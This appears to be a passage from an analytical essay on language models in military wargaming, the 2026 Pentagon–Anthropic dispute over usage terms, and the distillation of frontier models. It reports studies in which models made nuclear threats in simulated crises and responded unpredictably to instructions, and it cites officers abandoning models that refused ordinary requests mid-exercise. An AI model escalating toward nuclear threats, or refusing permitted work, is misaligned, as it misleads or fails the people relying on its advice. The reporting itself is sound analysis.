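Neither slip damages Panda and Reddie's main argument about the purpose of wargames, which is that a game between two models yields data on models but little evidence of how people would behave. Two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, so researchers put people into an invented crisis and watch how they decide. They can see which intelligence a player discounts, or whether working in a team makes people more aggressive, and afterwards they can ask the players why. In one such game, described by Jensen and colleagues in 2024, national security experts faced a nuclear rival whose AI capabilities were sometimes unknown to them. This made no significant difference to how they judged the risk of escalation. At one point players sent more reconnaissance to fill the gap in their knowledge,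 then softened their diplomacy in case the rival's AI misread it.

This applies to part of Payne's paper. He treats the games as evidence for and against theories about human leaders, such as the idea that credible threats keep the peace. He also says simulations must be calibrated against human reasoning, but he compares the models with theory and history rather than with people who played the same game.

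An earlier experiment did make that comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play out a crisis between a US carrier group and Chinese maritime militia near Taiwan. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same game. The experts and the models chose about half of the 21 possible actions at similar rates. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, matched the experts on the most actions, 16, while GPT-4o matched them on 9. In the simulated discussions, players made short statements and rarely disagreed. This "farcical harmony" persisted when the researchers told the models that players had to reach agreement through discussion. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the simulated teams' actions.

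Those models are now outdated, and newer ones may well argue more convincingly and stay in character. Such improvements would not fully answer Panda and Reddie's objection, because researchers would still need games with human players to check whether the models imitated people accurately. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, goes further, arguing that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how odd people are.

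The reply does not address one major reason for such games, which is that commanders need data on models if their officers ask models for advice. The planners at U.S. Forces Japan used a model from the same Claude Sonnet family as the one that made strategic nuclear threats in 64 percent of its games. Payne's rates do not apply to staff work, because a planner who asks for a framework is doing something very different from a fictional leader fighting for survival. But they are a good reason to test models as advisers, with and without a deadline, and under rules that don't reward escalation. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, recommends something similar, using open-ended wargames for now only to stress-test models that influence decisions. Before a game that uses a language model informs planning or crisis response, Matlin wants a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough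 for that use, which others can audit.

### Why models escalate

Panda and Reddie think models escalate because of their training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on an enemy believing it. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts do not reach the training data. Panda and Reddie admit they are reasoning under uncertainty, and they urge strategists to write more about restraint, partly so that future models can be trained on it.

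Jensen and colleagues had made a similar case in September 2024 but drawn a more reassuring conclusion. They wrote that when a model escalates, its training data were more escalatory than its users wanted, and that a model instructed to de-escalate will try to do so. On this view, developers and users can change how escalatory a model is, and they should instruct it carefully and test it for each use.

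Payne's results only partly fit this. Instructions clearly matter, since GPT-5.2 behaved so differently when it had a deadline. The classic texts could explain why all three models wrote fluently about credibility and resolve. They explain the differences between the models less well, since all three were presumably trained on them.

Instructions do not always work as intended either. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. The model may have put protecting service members above avoiding escalation, as instructed, but an officer who had added the list to make it less aggressive would have got the opposite result. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not react this way, so the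 same instructions can have different effects on different models. A headquarters would have to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game, in which AI players acted as two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, and concluded that the source of the escalation is still unknown. Researchers could narrow it down by keeping the model and scenario fixed and changing only the deadline, the scoring, or a sentence about what a state would lose by backing down. They could start from the code Payne has published for his simulation.

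### Models in games that people play

Panda and Reddie see a large role for models in supporting wargames with human players. Designing a game takes a lot of work, and between rounds the control team has to turn each side's orders into a new situation. Before the game, a model can draft the scenario and the events that put pressure on players, prepare answers to players' likely questions, and check the design for inconsistencies. During the game, it can suggest how an adversary might respond or help the control team judge whether an unusual move is plausible. Afterwards, it can search hundreds of pages of notes for places where a player's stated reasons did not match the decision.

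Some uses of language models in wargaming are already routine. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), written by a wargaming practitioner, describes models that draft scenarios, play a decent but imperfect adversary, record what players say and write the first draft of the report. The practitioner values scale most. People usually play a game only once or twice because it is expensive, but software can first run the scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions, which helps designers choose the version that people will play. Panda and Reddie's objection still applies to these runs, because they show the range of outcomes a model produces and may miss what people would do.

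Adjudication, which means deciding the result of each move, is the riskiest of these uses. If a model generates a ruling that a blockade has failed or that a warning shot sank a ship, the players react to it as fact, and the model's bias becomes part of the game's apparent findings. Matlin lists opaque adjudication and escalation through adjudication among the ways such games fail. The danger remains even when every player is human. A control team can reduce it by having a person make each ruling and by recording the model's suggestion and the reasons for accepting or rejecting it. The debrief can then separate the players' choices from the model's.

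## Dependence on frontier AI companies

The planners at U.S. Forces Japan used Claude to work on their campaign plan. The Defense Department has since stopped using Claude, after a dispute with its maker, Anthropic, over who decides what the military may do with it. A headquarters that builds its routines around a model needs to know who can change it or take it away.

### How a commercial model reaches a military user

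Officers reach an AI company's model through a government network and a software platform, and a contract and a usage policy govern how they use it.

| Stage | Who controls it | What they can change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI | What the model can do, what it refuses, and how long an old version stays available |
| Usage policy and contract | The developer writes the policy, and both sides must agree to the contract | The developer can reject new terms, and the department can demand them or cancel |
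| Platform | Palantir for Maven, Ask Sage for its own service, the department for GenAI.mil | Which models users can choose, and which data and tools those models can reach |
| Network | The department | Which software may run on it at all |

Palantir, a data analytics company, owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the military, although public money paid for its development (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). Language models are only one kind of tool inside Maven, so the platform can continue without a particular model. GenAI.mil, the department's own site for its whole workforce, opened in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini. That version is cleared for Impact Level 5, which includes sensitive but unclassified information (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Classified work runs on other networks,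 at Impact Levels 6 and 7.

A developer can apply its usage policy by training the model to refuse forbidden requests or by relying on the customer to obey the contract. The contract is harder to enforce on a classified network, where the developer may see little of what users ask.

### The break with Anthropic

The first prominent partnerships date from late 2024. In November Anthropic and Palantir announced they would offer Claude to American intelligence and defense agencies through Amazon's cloud. In December OpenAI announced it would work with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of the contract paperwork, which The Intercept sued to obtain.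 The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

According to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, the department accepted Anthropic's restrictions at the time. It also came to depend on the company. Until early 2026, Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

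A memo of 9 January 2026, quoted in AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, changed the terms. It gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The dates that follow come from a court opinion cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept such a clause. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

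The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Officials had previously used that label for vendors, such as Huawei, that were linked to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

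Nguyen's *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reproduces a 27 February post in which Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". In a later statement, the Pentagon said a vendor would "insert itself into the chain of command" and put troops at risk if it restricted the lawful use of a critical tool. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) also carries Amodei's reply that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

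Anthropic conceded much of the Pentagon's case. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also supported lawful foreign intelligence work. But he wanted the contract to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which he said earlier contracts had never included. He argued that AI can undermine democratic values in a few cases, and that current technology can't handle some uses safely and reliably.

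The two positions would have been equivalent if the law clearly forbade both uses. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei rejected the phrase "all lawful uses" because American law permits the kind of domestic surveillance he wanted to exclude. Rosen notes that the directive requiring tests of lethal autonomous systems before deployment is internal policy, not statute, so the department can rewrite it. A promise to stay within the law therefore lets the government of the day set the limits. The Pentagon thinks the government should set them, but Anthropic did not want to rely on that.

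The Pentagon's objection to the terms was understandable, but its response was harder to justify. Rosen notes that it could have ended the contract or reopened the competition. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, goes further and calls Hegseth's declaration a power play aimed at destroying the company. OpenAI's agreement makes the response harder to explain. OpenAI accepted the "lawful purposes" clause, but Rosen writes that it reportedly obtained limits on domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons. It also reportedly secured a rule that its models run only in the cloud, and a place for its own security-cleared engineers inside the Pentagon. According to Scientific American, OpenAI added the surveillance limits only after an outcry from its staff and the public. How much those limits bind the Pentagon depends on their exact wording,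 and many of the contract papers The Intercept obtained are heavily redacted.

Hegseth had used two different laws, and the cases went to two courts. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as retaliation. "The record is slim," she wrote of the government's evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the other case, had refused in April to suspend the other designation during the war against Iran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict. On 25 September they ruled two to one that the department had "ample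 support" for treating Claude's continued presence in its systems as a security risk.

The exclusion therefore stands, despite Lin's ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

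### Guardrails built for the public

In September 2024, well before the dispute, Jensen and colleagues argued in War on the Rocks that limits designed for the public can be wrong for soldiers. Companies train public models to refuse requests that look harmful, but these guardrails respond to the wording of a question regardless of who asks it. A drug enforcement officer, for example, may need to ask about narcotics. They wrote that commercial guardrails are "unwarranted or even dangerous" in some military situations. The refusals that Scale AI's Tadross described, which made officers give up on a model mid-exercise, are a mild example of this problem.

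The essay's main example is a strike team that has no time for a lecture from a model about its orders. The published sentence describes the order as "lawful and unethical", which may be a slip for "lawful and ethical". If the order is ethical, the refusal is an error that a developer can correct by training the model on military tasks, but if the order is unethical, the essay argues for a model that sets ethics aside once an order is legal.

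On either reading, the argument only weakly supports the Pentagon against Anthropic. The company had already loosened its terms for national security customers. The two remaining exclusions were contract terms covering whole categories of use, so they would have applied even if Claude had answered every question. Jensen and colleagues also wrote that the models of 2024 were not reliable enough to act on their own, which is close to Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons.

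According to a companion article to Biddle's, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for AI designed to rarely refuse requests. Such a model would spare officers many pointless refusals. It would also make the contract's wording more important, since the model would be less likely to refuse a use the contract forbids.

### Replacing Claude, and renting the rest

On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In August ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for unclassified work, and a government version of Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil.

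Getting rid of Claude was harder. In mid-July the Air Force told large contractors to strip Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month they learned they could disregard the order for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The National Security Agency went on using Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, even though the Pentagon had labeled the company a security risk. The agency's senior officials argued that finding flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without the model.

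Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's products, and that everything on Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October officials confirmed to the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several sources told the BBC that Claude had remained in use until the start of that month, including in operations against Iran (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). This is consistent with Michael's account if the late use was outside Maven. The removal took about seven months.

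Michael said that Maven users preferred the newer ChatGPT versions to Claude and found Grok much faster, but he gave no measurements. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with it equaled four hours on government systems. That comparison is unfair to the replacement models, because the official blamed the setup of GenAI.mil, which could not access an inbox or let the official build agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).

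Michael also called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop one and gives less leverage to any developer that wants to hold out for restrictions. But the models are not interchangeable, as the differences between the three in Payne's simulated crises showed. The department also still depends on Palantir, whose platform holds the data. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee such systems, starting with the data, and to accept the extra upfront cost.

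*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Central Command's use of Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, as evidence that AI is "now at the heart of American warfighting". In the November podcast *The Pentagon-Silicon Complex and the Rise of the Neo-Primes*, Weinberger and Panter (2026) discuss what happens when a military depends on technology it does not own. Weinberger, who edits the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, covers the Pentagon's disputes with both Anthropic and SpaceX, and argues that the tech industry's split from the military was about money more than ideology.

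Google only partly fits that view. It left Project Maven, which produced the Maven system, in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, but by 2025 it held one of the $200 million contracts. Anthropic fits it less well, since it lost government business by refusing a clause. The SpaceX dispute instead shows that having more suppliers does not free the Pentagon from disputes with them, because SpaceX is also one of the eight companies the department chose in May.

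### Copying a model by asking it questions

In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) argues that the military's most advanced systems rely on models that AI companies also sell to the public, so an adversary can learn from those models without breaking into a military network. No contract with the Pentagon would remove this weakness.

The method is distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. They send the teacher many questions and collect its answers and any reasoning it shows. Then they adjust the student's weights until it gives similar answers to the same questions. This is cheaper than ordinary training because the student learns from finished answers and does not have to find every pattern in a vast amount of raw text. It also works when the teacher's weights are secret, since the developers need only its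 output.

Elbaum's cost example makes distillation look cheaper than it is. He cites a 2023 Stanford project that achieved results similar to those of Meta's Llama for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Llama. But the Stanford team started from Llama and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 was in addition to the $82,000. A rival that wants a strong distilled model still needs a strong base model and the chips to train it, so export controls on chips still have some effect.

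Elbaum also calls distillation a major driver of China's progress. On Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, the gap between the top American and Chinese models shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. The figures don't show how much of this came from distillation rather than Chinese companies' own research. Elbaum grants that access to the best model is not enough without successful testing and integration, and a copied chatbot does not include a military's data or the system built around it.

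He recommends that the Pentagon place liaisons inside AI companies. When the liaisons see a breakthrough coming, the company would give the military exclusive use of the new model for a period before public release, and the department would quickly adapt it with fresh data from the field. The exclusivity should work while it lasts, because outsiders cannot query a model that is not on sale. But the company would have to postpone revenue, which gives it one more thing to bargain over. The head start also helps little unless the military can start using the model before the period ends, and replacing Claude with models already on the market took from late February to early October.
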